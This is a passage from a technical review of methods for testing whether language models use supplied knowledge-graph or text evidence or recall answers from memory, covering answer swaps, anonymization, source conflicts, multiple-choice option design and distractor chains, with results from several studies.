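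An answer counts as adherent if it matches the altered name, resistant if it matches the original one, and incorrect if it matches neither. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, which wrote the final answers. The original graph has no altered names, so an adherent answer there is a correct one. Without evidence, the model matched the reference answer on 58% of the questions.

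| Version of the graph | GCR: adherent | GCR: resistant | GCR: incorrect | RoG: adherent | RoG: resistant | RoG: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | – | 13% | 80% | – | 20% |
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 37% | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 27% | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Incomprehensible | 24% | 21% | 55% | 7% | 35% | 58% |

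With readable names, the model gave the altered answer far more often than the original one. The memorization ratio on the slight version was 30% for RoG and 14% for GCR. The model gave these original answers despite instructions in the prompt to use only the paths and a warning that the answer might look wrong or incomprehensible.

However, more of the failures were incorrect answers than resistant ones, and the swap didn't cause all the incorrect answers, since 13–20% of answers were already incorrect with the original graph. A fall in adherence therefore overstates how often the model answered from memory.

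The meaningless strings had a much larger effect. RoG's memorization ratio rose to 83%, mostly because adherent answers almost disappeared. Freebase uses similar codes for nodes that have no name, and a model that skips such codes when looking for an answer will normally be right, so the rise doesn't show a sudden preference for memory.

Dell'Oro ran the full-size GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions because of the cost. On the readable versions, it followed the graph 57–62% of the time with GCR and 40–42% with RoG. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20 points wide, too wide to show whether the larger model follows the graph more or less often than the small one. The two models did differ on meaningless strings. With GCR, GPT-4.1 gave the string in 41% of cases and the small model in 24%. With RoG, GPT-4.1 gave the original answer in 57% of cases and the small model in 35%.

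### Was the altered path missing, or did the model not follow it?

A model can't follow a path it never received, so Dell'Oro checked whether the paths for each question included a correct one, meaning a path that contains a shortest route from an entity in the question to an answer. The table shows how often they did, and how often GPT-4.1-nano was adherent in those cases.

| Version of the graph | GCR: correct path found | GCR: adherent if found | RoG: correct path found | RoG: adherent if found |
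|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Slight | 91% | 70% | 87% | 56% |
| Significant | 88% | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Comical | 93% | 68% | 87% | 47% |
| Incomprehensible | 85% | 28% | 87% | 8% |

RoG found a correct path equally often in every version of the graph, as expected, since its planner doesn't see the altered names. GCR found one less often when the names changed, which suggests that the names influence its choice of paths. In both systems, however, 75–86% of the non-adherent answers on the altered graphs came from questions where the model had a correct path, so missing paths explain only a minority of the failures.

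In those cases, the model may have misread the evidence and picked an entity from the wrong path, rather than recalled the answer from memory. The correct path was one of several, and fewer than half of the relation paths from RoG were correct.

Adherence to the graph was slightly higher on questions that the model could answer unaided than on questions that it couldn't. On the slight version, with a correct path available, GCR was adherent on 72% of the questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without evidence and on 67% of the others. For RoG the figures were 57% and 54%. If memory were pulling the model away from the graph, adherence should have been clearly lower on the questions it knew. Those questions may have been easier in general, which would hide some of the influence of memory, but the comparison still gives little reason to think that memory was the main cause of the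 failures.

The division into known and unknown questions is also unreliable. Dell'Oro read 100 of the unaided answers marked as wrong and found that 44 were right. These had usually been marked wrong because the reference list was incomplete or out of date. Only 29 were plainly wrong. Many others were too general, such as New York City where the reference said Manhattan. The "unknown" group therefore includes many questions that the model answered correctly, and the true difference between the groups could be two or three times as large as the measured one.

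GCR's higher adherence might not come entirely from better paths either. Its prompt puts the instruction to use only the paths at the end, after the paths and the question, while RoG's prompt puts it at the beginning. Dell'Oro didn't test the two prompts separately, and the wording and order of a prompt had large effects in the tests on text.

#### Think-on-Graph

ToG produced no path for 77% of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and for about half with GPT-4.1. When there was a path, GPT-4.1-nano was adherent on 0–4% of the altered questions and resistant on 29–47%. These figures probably reflect a setup that didn't work rather than extreme reliance on memory. Even on the original graph, the model was correct on only 29% of the questions for which it had a path, half its score with no evidence. Other researchers have had much better results with ToG, such as the 78.5% on WebQSP with GPT-4o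 that Fang, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *KARPA*. ToG's standard prompt also tells the model to use the triples "and your knowledge", so a model that gives the original answer is still following the prompt.

### Cutting the path as well as swapping the answer

A larger study combines the swap with other changes to the same graph. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, took 4,028 questions about Wikidata and prepared five graphs for each. One example asks what currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. The five graphs are:

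- the original, with a path from Paris to France to the euro
- a broken graph, with one link of that path missing
- a graph with added entities of the right type, such as the French franc as a former currency
- a graph with added entities that have many connections, such as Europe
- a swapped graph, in which the French franc takes the place of the euro

The four answer options stay the same, and in the same order, for all five graphs. They include the original answer, the substitute, "insufficient information" and one other entity. The correct option is the substitute for the swapped graph, "insufficient information" for the broken graph and the original answer for the rest. A model that always recalls the euro would get three of the five right, so a high score on the other two is what sets a reader of the graph apart. (Another design, in a benchmark called BRINK, removes the direct fact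 but leaves a longer route to the answer.)

Pham and colleagues gave the complete graphs to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, so a failure to retrieve the path couldn't explain its errors. It chose the correct option 57.2% of the time overall and 55.4% of the time with broken graphs. These figures imply an average of about 58% on the four graphs that supported an answer. As in Dell'Oro's results, supplying the right facts didn't ensure that the model used them.

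When Pham and colleagues added notes on which facts were relevant to the question, accuracy rose for every graph that supported an answer and fell for broken graphs, which were missing a link. The remaining facts in a broken graph are still about Paris, France and currencies, so they look relevant even though they no longer support an answer. Adding a separate check on whether the whole graph was sufficient to answer the question raised accuracy on broken graphs to 67.9%. This suggests that some of the wrong answers on broken graphs come from overrating related facts rather than from recall.

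### Hiding the names instead of swapping them

Anonymizing the graph is an alternative to swapping. The tester replaces real names or identifiers with meaningless ones, so the model has no stored facts about them and the graph contradicts nothing the model has learned. The tester then measures how much accuracy falls.

Fang and colleagues replaced specific details in WebQSP with placeholders and tested about 300 questions. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 77.8% to 64.3% for RoG and from 73.6% to 64.2% for ToG. It fell less for their own system, KARPA, from 86.4% to 82.3%. KARPA has a language model propose relation paths, then uses a separate program to find the most similar paths in the graph, so it may depend less on recognizing the entities along the way. *HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) also tests graph question answering with both the original wording and invented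 words.

A model can recall the answer from a name such as "Warsaw", but it can also infer from the name that the entity is a city, which helps it choose between paths. Anonymizing removes both kinds of help, so the fall doesn't measure recall alone.

#### Identifiers in database queries

Anonymizing gives clearer evidence of recall when the model has to write identifiers itself. In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) asked 11 open models to turn questions into SPARQL, the language for querying Wikidata. Wikidata identifies everything by a code. Skype, for example, is Q40984, and "developer" is P178. The models received each question in three ways: alone, with the correct codes, and with random codes (such as 6211 for Skype) and no mention of Wikidata. The researchers translated the random codes back before running the queries.

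On QALD-9-plus, a widely used question set, the best model without any codes was Mistral-Large, which got 6% of the queries right. It got 61% right with the real codes and 46% with the random ones. Switching from real to random codes lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 72B less, from 56% to 50%, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 24% to 8%.

The errors are better evidence of recall than the fall in accuracy. Several models wrote real Wikidata codes even though the prompt contained only random ones, at a rate of 32% for Mistral-Large, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models must have produced these codes from memory, so a real code indicates recall, just as the original answer does in a swap test.

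Language models store some Wikidata codes. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, gave models a name and asked for the matching code. GPT-4 was right for 74% of the most common entities and 48% of somewhat less common ones, while Llama-3-70B was right for 36% and 19%. A test with real identifiers therefore gives a model another chance to rely on memory, even if the question's answer is hidden.

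Gashkov and colleagues also tested models on MCWQ, a rarely used question set. The best model got 15% of these queries right with real codes and 1% with random ones. The researchers attribute the gap between the two question sets to memorization, since rewriting the MCWQ questions in better English didn't raise the scores. But difficulty could explain much of the gap, because MCWQ questions often combine several conditions and need more complicated queries, which better English doesn't simplify.

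### Test questions that leaked into training

A system can also memorize how to answer a question without memorizing the answer. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) is a harder dataset that extends WebQSP's questions, and RoG's developers trained it on the training questions of both. Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, found that over half of each dataset's test questions, or variants of them, appear in the other's training questions.

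Retraining RoG on each set separately lowered the share of questions with a correct answer from 86.7% to 82.2% on WebQSP and from 61.9% to 60.6% on CWQ. The losses were larger on questions with more hops, and people usually take success on these questions as the best evidence of reasoning. On WebQSP questions whose answers are in the graph, RoG lost 3 points on one-hop questions and 8 on two-hop questions. On CWQ questions with three or more hops, its score fell from 43.3% to 33.3%. Training on one set also gives RoG fewer examples to learn from, so the leak may not account for the whole loss.

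Swapping the answers wouldn't reveal this kind of memorization. If RoG's planner memorized during training that a question needs the relations "born in" and "located in", its path still works after Chile replaces Poland, because the relations haven't changed. The system then gives the altered answer and seems to have reasoned. Dell'Oro used the RoG model that its developers had released, so some of the correct paths in the thesis may come from memorized questions. Anonymizing the entities wouldn't reveal this memorization either if the relations keep their names.

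Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on WebQSP with randomly chosen triples. The model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly with no triples and 60.1% with random ones, but only 33.5% when the researchers removed the random triples that contained an answer. Having the right name in the prompt therefore helps a lot, even if no path leads to it. The fall below 51.9% shows that irrelevant facts can keep a model from answering questions it could otherwise answer from memory.

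### When the graph and a text disagree

So far the altered graph has been the model's only evidence. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, supplied triples and passages together and made one of the two sources false. They call their benchmark ConflictQA, a name Xie and colleagues had already used in 2023 for questions where the evidence contradicts the model's memory. The ConflictQA in *ConflictRAG* (2026) seems to be the older one.

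Zhao and colleagues started from WebQSP and CWQ. They searched the graph for paths to each correct answer, and three people checked that every path supported it. For the text, they took the opening of the answer's Wikipedia page and had GPT-4o add the relevant fact if it was missing. To create a conflict, they had GPT-4o propose a plausible wrong answer. They then replaced the correct answer with it in the triples, or had GPT-4o write a Wikipedia-style passage supporting it.

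Either source is enough to answer 802 of the questions. The table shows F1 and exact match for four of the 12 models on these questions. Every model's prompt included a warning that the triples and texts might conflict.

| Model | Both sources true (F1 / exact match) | False triples, true text | True triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 / 87.3 | 46.7 / 32.1 | 68.5 / 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 / 85.4 | 54.4 / 32.7 | 70.4 / 46.6 |
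| o3-mini | 90.1 / 86.9 | 51.0 / 38.0 | 66.7 / 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 / 76.3 | 21.9 / 7.6 | 76.2 / 52.4 |

All four models did worse when the triples were false than when the text was false, so they seem to rely more on triples. This may be because a triple states its fact in a few words, while the passage contains the same fact among several hundred words. The preference can change with the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised exact match in 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but it made weaker models such as Qwen3-8B worse when the text was false. Models often cited the text's detail as the reason for relying on it.

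The exact-match scores also make the models look worse than they are. Some answers included both candidates, as when GPT-4o gave "Los Angeles, New York City" for a place of death. Such an answer gets an F1 of about 67 but no credit for exact match when only one answer is correct. Naming both is a reasonable response when a model's sources may conflict.

Memory's role is harder to determine, because one of the two sources always supports the real answer, which the model may also remember. When the passages in Xie and colleagues' test disagreed, GPT-4 tended to favour the answer it remembered, but GPT-5.1's low scores with false triples suggest that memory often doesn't determine the answer when the false evidence is short and explicit.

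The other 430 questions require joint reasoning over the triples and the text. One asks in which city the film that won the 2018 Golden Lion was shot. The graph identifies the film as *Roma*, and the two sources give different filming locations. For these questions, the researchers added false evidence to the true evidence instead of replacing it. GPT-5.1's F1 fell by about 21 points with false triples and 20 with false text, so it relied on triples only slightly more than on text here. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons before answering lost 9 points with false triples and 33 with false text. Models therefore don't always rely on graphs more than on text.

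Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce these preferences by having a model list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. On questions that either source alone could answer, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 54.4 to 63.3 when the triples were false but lowered it from 70.4 to 63.7 when the text was false. The two scores became almost equal, which suggests that GPT-4o had stopped favouring triples but had not become much better at telling which source was false.

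## What does replacing the candidate answers test?

The options in a multiple-choice question also give a model information. It can compare them, rule some out, or detect that the answer it would otherwise give is missing. Changing only the options can therefore change what a swapped item measures.

### Four lists for the same question

The table compares four lists of candidate answers for the Chile swap, in which the triples place Marie Curie's birthplace, Warsaw, in Chile. The last column shows how an imaginary model answers 100 such questions. The model follows the evidence on 40, recalls the original answer on 40 and has no answer on 20. When it has no answer, or its answer isn't on the list, it picks one of the four options at random.

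| Options | Evidence supports | Memory supports | Choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Chile, France, Germany | Chile | Poland | Chile 45, Poland 45, others 10 |
| Chile, France, Germany, Austria | Chile | Nothing listed | Chile 55, others 45 |
| Poland, France, Germany, Austria | Nothing listed | Poland | Poland 55, others 45 |
| France, Germany, Austria, none of the others | None of the others | None of the others | None of the others 85, others 15 |

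Taking Poland off the list raises the score for following the evidence from 45 to 55 and lowers the memorization ratio from 50% to zero, although the model hasn't changed. The model still recalls Poland on 40 questions but can't choose it. The real distortion could be much larger, because the model may not pick at random on those questions. If it always picks Chile, the only option that the prompt mentions, the score rises to 85.

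Comparing results on the two lists is still useful. If a model chooses Chile much more often once Poland is no longer an option, then having Poland on the list was drawing it away from the evidence. If it keeps missing Chile, it probably failed to read or join the triples, and recall of Poland can't be the whole problem.

The third list has no right answer under the evidence, so a model that read the triples correctly has to guess or answer from memory. The tester may then mistake a guess for recall. Replacing Austria with "none of the others" fixes this by giving a model that follows the evidence a correct option.

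The fourth list can't separate evidence from memory, so it tests only whether the model will reject three wrong answers.

Random guessing gets 25% on any four-option list with one right answer (33% with three options, 20% with five). On the first list, a guesser picks Poland and Chile equally often, so its memorization ratio is 50% even though it has neither recalled nor read anything. If it can rule out France and Germany, it picks each of the other two half the time, and the ratio is still 50%. The usual correction for guessing, where a is accuracy and M the number of options, is

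κ = (a − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes 0.20.

### FaithEval keeps both answers on the list

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used the first kind of list. Its counterfactual part has 1,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, with three to five options each. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random as the substitute answer and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The real answer is that wood is buoyant, but the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, which makes "wood is magnetic" the correct option. The options stay the same, and the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage.

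The exact wording of the substitute answer appeared in 68.9% of the passages. The results followed the same pattern when the researchers counted only those passages.

Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the real answer 96.3% of the time. With the passage, it chose the substitute answer 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 95% of the time on a sample of the questions.

Ming and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as a sharp decline, but the two percentages count different answers. Without the passage, GPT-4o chose the original answer 96.3% of the time, so it could have chosen the substitute at most 3.7% of the time. With the passage, it chose the substitute 47.5% of the time, an increase of at least 43.8 percentage points.

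*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this baseline for three small open models. Without the passage, they gave the substitute answer on 4–8% of the questions, well below chance, because they could usually recall the real one. With the passage, the rates rose to 63.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 61.9% for Mistral 7B and 53.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. All three followed the false passages more often than GPT-4o did, though the two studies may have worded their prompts differently. GPT-4o may have recalled more of the science or been better at detecting that the passage was wrong.

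The score also doesn't show which answers GPT-4o chose the other 52.5% of the time. Because the original answer is on the list, a tester can count how often the model picks it to distinguish recall or rejection of the passage from misreading.

Zhang and colleagues also had the models write out what they knew about each question, compare it with the passage and reason about the differences before answering. This raised the scores to between 71.8% and 81.7%. Many of the earlier failures were therefore not due to an inability to read the passage.

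These scores are all for 2024 models and are far below the 98–99% at which Jeripity Venkata's newer models repeated a single false sentence. The questions may explain part of the gap. A false claim about an obscure person is easy to accept, but the claim that wood is magnetic contradicts basic science, and FaithEval also offers the real answer as an option.

### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

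Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used the fourth kind of list, with no evidence in the prompt. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which is then correct because the remaining options are all wrong. They argue that a model can't reach this option by association, because its wording is unrelated to the question, so the model must check and reject every alternative.

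They applied this to two sets of questions, each in English and Spanish. They kept 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public collection covering 57 school and university subjects, and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a private set of university-entrance questions written in Spanish. The table shows accuracy for seven of the 16 models in each set's original language.

| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: replaced | UNED-Access: original | UNED-Access: replaced |
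|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 48% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

The researchers report average relative losses in accuracy of 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. Mean accuracy on the English MMLU questions fell by 36 percentage points, from 66% to 30%.

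Relative losses also make weak models look better than they are. Llama 2 7B had the third-smallest relative loss on MMLU, 27.5%, but its original accuracy was 40% on questions where guessing gets 25%. Corrected for guessing, its score fell from 0.20 to 0.05, a loss of almost three quarters.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the losses largely to memorization. The larger loss on MMLU fits this explanation, because models have probably seen its public questions in training, although MMLU and UNED-Access also differ in subject and level. They also state that models lost more on questions in their original language, where the exact wording is more likely to be familiar, but their averages show slightly larger losses in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation, and the loss on UNED-Access was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2%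 in English translation.

The argument itself also has a problem, because a model that remembers that Warsaw is in Poland and sees that Poland isn't on the list can choose "none of the others" without further reasoning. The replacement penalizes a model for choosing the nearest option, not for recalling the answer.

#### The same test in medicine

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed "none of the other answers" as correct in only 68. Automatic replacement is risky because exam questions often ask for the best option, and removing it can leave a second-best option that is still defensible. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to remove questions whose lists already contained phrases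 like "all of the above", but this filter wouldn't catch that problem. Some of the errors they counted may therefore have been reasonable answers.

On the 68 confirmed questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues had every model reason step by step, so the losses can't all come from answering too hastily. The two models trained to reason did best, as they did on the Spanish questions. The sample is small, though, and DeepSeek-R1's entire loss is six answers.

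### Why "none of the others" is hard to choose

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, and the weakest model in the study scored 3%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so these models must have been avoiding "none of the others" or consistently preferring one of the wrong options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from exams that "none of the others" is common but seldom right. If so, a low score is partly due to this habit and can't be attributed entirely to memorized answers.

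Arithmetic gives a way to check this, because a model normally has to calculate the answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 300 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths. Each problem had five options, the last of them "none of the above". The model chose correctly on 85% of problems when the right number was listed, but on only 32% when it was always missing and the last option was correct. With "something else" as the last option, the scores were 84% and 17%. Arithmetic mistakes should have made the model choose the last option more often, because a miscalculated answer will often not be on the list. The low scores therefore probably reflect a tendency to avoid that option, and they also depended on how it was worded.

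Newer models can still have trouble when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had each of ten models rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became correct, then asked the same model to answer its own question. After correction for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.21, so GPT-5.2's score is compatible with guessing. However, the error may be in the rewriting step, since a model that accidentally leaves a right answer among the options is correct to choose it afterwards.

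A fairer comparison would include "none of the others" in every list and make it correct in only some of them. The tester could then see how often a model picks that option when it is wrong and when it is right.

### What models can do with the options alone

Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four models only the answer options from three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points. The researchers found no evidence that memorization alone explained this.

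Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, the source of FaithEval's questions. A model may therefore lean towards FaithEval's original answers before it reads the question, because the answer lists were written around them.

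The researchers also read 180 of the models' reasoning traces. In some, the model used a shallow trick, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled some out or tried to work out the missing question. When models that guessed the question chose the right option, their guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. A model can therefore use real knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. Both shallow tricks and real knowledge are a problem for a swap test, because the model isn't using the evidence.

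A replacement option can give a model a clue by standing out from the others. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't see the question, which asked how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model correctly picked the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong. In the first Curie list, Chile is the only country outside Europe, so a model might choose or dismiss it as the odd one out, and Spain would be a better substitute.

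#### Controls

The tester can check for this by showing the model only the list, without the question or the evidence. If it picks Chile 40% of the time, the list alone biases the model towards Chile, and 25% is the wrong baseline. The tester can then add the question, still without the evidence, to see what the model chooses from memory and the list together. Zhang and colleagues measured this second baseline on FaithEval. Only a rise above it is evidence that the triples or the passage made a difference.

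*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites findings that models are also sensitive to the order of the options, and even to an extra space at the end of the question. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that accuracy and sensitivity to order diverge, so an accurate model may still change its answer when the options are reordered. If "none of the others" takes the old answer's place in the order, a model that has memorized the letter of that answer, such as "B", will still be right.

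Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. A model that always picks B then scores 25%. If the tester gives credit only when the model picks the right option in all four rotations, a model that guesses independently each time gets credit for one question in 256 on average.

The number of options should stay the same throughout. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that accuracy fell with more options, including when models reasoned step by step. Replacing an option with "none of the others" or "unknown" is therefore safer than adding it as an extra option.

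Without an "unknown" option, a forced choice hides uncertainty. A model that gives Chile only a slightly higher probability than Poland picks the same answer as one that gives Chile nearly all the probability, and the tester counts both as following the evidence. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) offers the original answer, the substitute and "unknown" as choices on a question set called ConFiQA. On multi-hop questions where every step had been altered, Llama 3.1 8B chose the substitute only 15.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt, less than half the 33% expected from guessing. But that score doesn't show whether the model otherwise chose the original answer from memory or chose "unknown", so the tester should report the three choices separately.

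Another solution is to hide the options at first. One method in *A, B, C, or Stable?* has the model answer freely, then uses a second prompt to match its answer to the list. If the answer is imperfect, the second prompt asks for the closest option. This instruction would need changing for a list without Poland or Chile, because the answer "Poland" might be matched to "Germany". *C³PO* (2026), a test that includes counterfactual questions about several kinds of media, avoids options because they encourage guessing and elimination. It compares the model's free answer with the reference answer, and if the wording differs, a second model judges whether they mean the same thing.

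## How can a swapped question require reasoning and not just copying?

In the Marie Curie example, a model can pass the Chile swap, or the Lisbon swap when the evidence also names the country, by copying the country from the evidence. Even a program that always outputs the last entity in the evidence would pass both. It would never give the original answer, so its memorization ratio would be zero, and it would appear to use the evidence perfectly.

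A language model is unlikely to follow such a crude rule, but it could pick the only entity of the type the question asks for. In an example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model received the question "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" and a paragraph stating that Greenfield is the seat of Hancock County, Indiana. It correctly answered Hancock County, but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had probably picked the county in the paragraph without connecting it to Dismore.

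One way to detect this is to alter information needed for the answer and check whether the model still answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, paired each question with two sets of passages, one sufficient to answer it and one with the key information altered, so that the model should decline. On the multi-hop questions, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 41.3% of the time with the insufficient passages, and 79.1% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. Some of these answers came from memory rather than copying, so answering without sufficient evidence suggests that the model took a shortcut but doesn't show which one.

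Testers have also tried to design questions that a model can't answer by copying. They can surround a rewritten chain of facts with misleading ones, delete the fact that states the answer, or leave out one step that the model must supply from memory.

### Rewriting the whole chain and adding false trails

CRiT-QA starts from the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue, which are broken into steps, each with an answer. A language model turns the steps into a chain of triples and invents a new object for each triple. The relations and the entities named in the question stay the same. If an old object was also the subject of a later triple, the new object replaces it there too, so the chain stays connected. The language model then rewrites the supporting passages to fit the new chain, changing both the names and the sentences around them.

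The Curie chain might become (Marie Curie, born in, Velmora) and (Velmora, located in, Tarsund). This doesn't prevent copying, because Tarsund is still the only country in the evidence. Yun and colleagues therefore add distractor chains, which are false trails that lead to wrong answers. A question with N hops gets N of them, and each leaves the correct chain at a different hop. Their objects have the same types as the correct ones, so a question about a country comes with several countries. For the Curie question, they could look like this:

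- **Leaving at the first hop:** (Marie Curie, studied in, Brenholt) and (Brenholt, located in, Quessia).
- **Leaving at the second hop:** (Velmora, trades with, Ardonia).

A model that picks a country at random now has a one in three chance of being right. To reason its way to the answer, it has to rule out Quessia by distinguishing Curie's birthplace from Brenholt, where Curie studied, and rule out Ardonia by checking how that country is related to Velmora.

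A distractor chain tests the first hop properly only if it ends with the same relation as the correct chain. Yun and colleagues, however, give the distractor hops relations with different meanings from the original ones. If the first distractor chain ended with (Brenholt, exports to, Quessia), for example, Tarsund would be the only country that anything is located in, and a model could find it without using the first hop.

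#### What the changes did to the scores

Yun and colleagues told every model to answer only from the passages. The table shows exact-match scores for two models as the researchers changed the evidence.

| Evidence | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Rewritten passages | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Rewritten passages and distractors | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| No passages | 0.00 | 0.00 |

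The distractors lowered both models' scores less than the rewriting did. If Gemini had been choosing the only entity of the right type, adding several rival entities should have reduced its score by far more than 3 points. The small fall suggests that Gemini was mostly doing something better than matching types, although Yun and colleagues stress how vulnerable the models are to false trails.

The true fall may be larger. Elsewhere, Yun and colleagues report a score of 44.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro with the same kind of evidence. This fits the model's scores for two, three and four hops better than 47.74 does, because all three are below 47.74. If 44.27 is correct, the distractors lowered the score by 6.6 points.

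Yun and colleagues attribute the drop in scores on rewritten passages to the difficulty of overriding memorized facts. The scores can't confirm this because they record only whether a model gave the invented answer. A model that returned to the original answer and one that failed to follow the new text are both marked wrong.

The score of zero without passages confirms only that models can't recall the correct answers, which follows from the design, since nobody could know that Velmora is in Tarsund. The models may well have given the original answers to many of these questions. Yun and colleagues describe a model that, without any passage, could name the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A model with that kind of memory could still rely on it instead of the rewritten passages.

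Scores generally fell as the chains got longer:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |

A four-hop question has four distractor chains and a two-hop question has two, so the fall may come from longer reasoning, more distractor chains, or both. Using the same number of distractor chains at every length would help separate the two effects. The original four-hop questions may also have been harder.

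#### One false hop or several

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real names instead of invented ones in *Context-DPO*. They built ConFiQA, the question set mentioned in the previous section, from Wikidata facts about popular Wikipedia topics, which models are likely to know. It has one single-hop part and two multi-hop parts with chains of two to four hops. Each part has 6,000 questions.

In the part called Multi-hop Reasoning, one randomly chosen triple gets a false object of the same type as the true one, and the chain continues from that object with true facts. In Multi-Conflicts, every triple is false. One question is who is head of state in the country where the footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen. In the true chain, Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. In the Multi-Conflicts version, he is a citizen of the United States, whose head of state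 is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.

For each subject in the chain, GPT-4 wrote a description that included the relevant true fact. Bi and colleagues then replaced the names and joined the descriptions in the order of the chain. The last description therefore always contains the answer, and a model could look there for a name of the right type. This shortcut is less reliable than copying from a bare triple because the description contains other names, but shuffling the descriptions would be safer. Each question needs its own passages, because at most 356 of 1,000 altered questions can be combined without conflicts, according to *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026).

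The Bobby Moore question has a third informative answer. A model that takes the United States from the passage and recalls its head of state from memory would answer Joe Biden, who was president when Bi and colleagues made the question. That answer requires joint reasoning, but it counts as neither the original answer nor the altered one. The table shows how GPT-4o's answers divided.

| Part of ConFiQA | Altered answer | Original answer | Neither |
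|---|---|---|---|
| Single hop | 12.1% | 56.7% | 31.2% |
| Multi-hop Reasoning | 8.1% | 48.6% | 43.3% |
| Multi-Conflicts | 1.6% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

More than two thirds of the answers in Multi-Conflicts were scored as neither the altered answer nor the original. Some could be mixtures like Joe Biden, where the model followed one false fact from the passage and replaced another with a true one from memory. To identify these mixtures, a tester would have to work out in advance which answer each combination of passage and memory leads to. The scoring was also strict, since an answer that mentioned both the altered and the original name didn't count as altered.

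### Removing the fact that states the answer

In a knowledge graph, the tester can delete the triple that states the answer and leave others that imply it. After the Chile swap, for example, the tester could replace (Warsaw, located in, Chile) with (Warsaw, located in, Mazovia) and (Mazovia, located in, Chile). The name "Chile" still appears, but the model has to combine the two triples to connect it to Warsaw.

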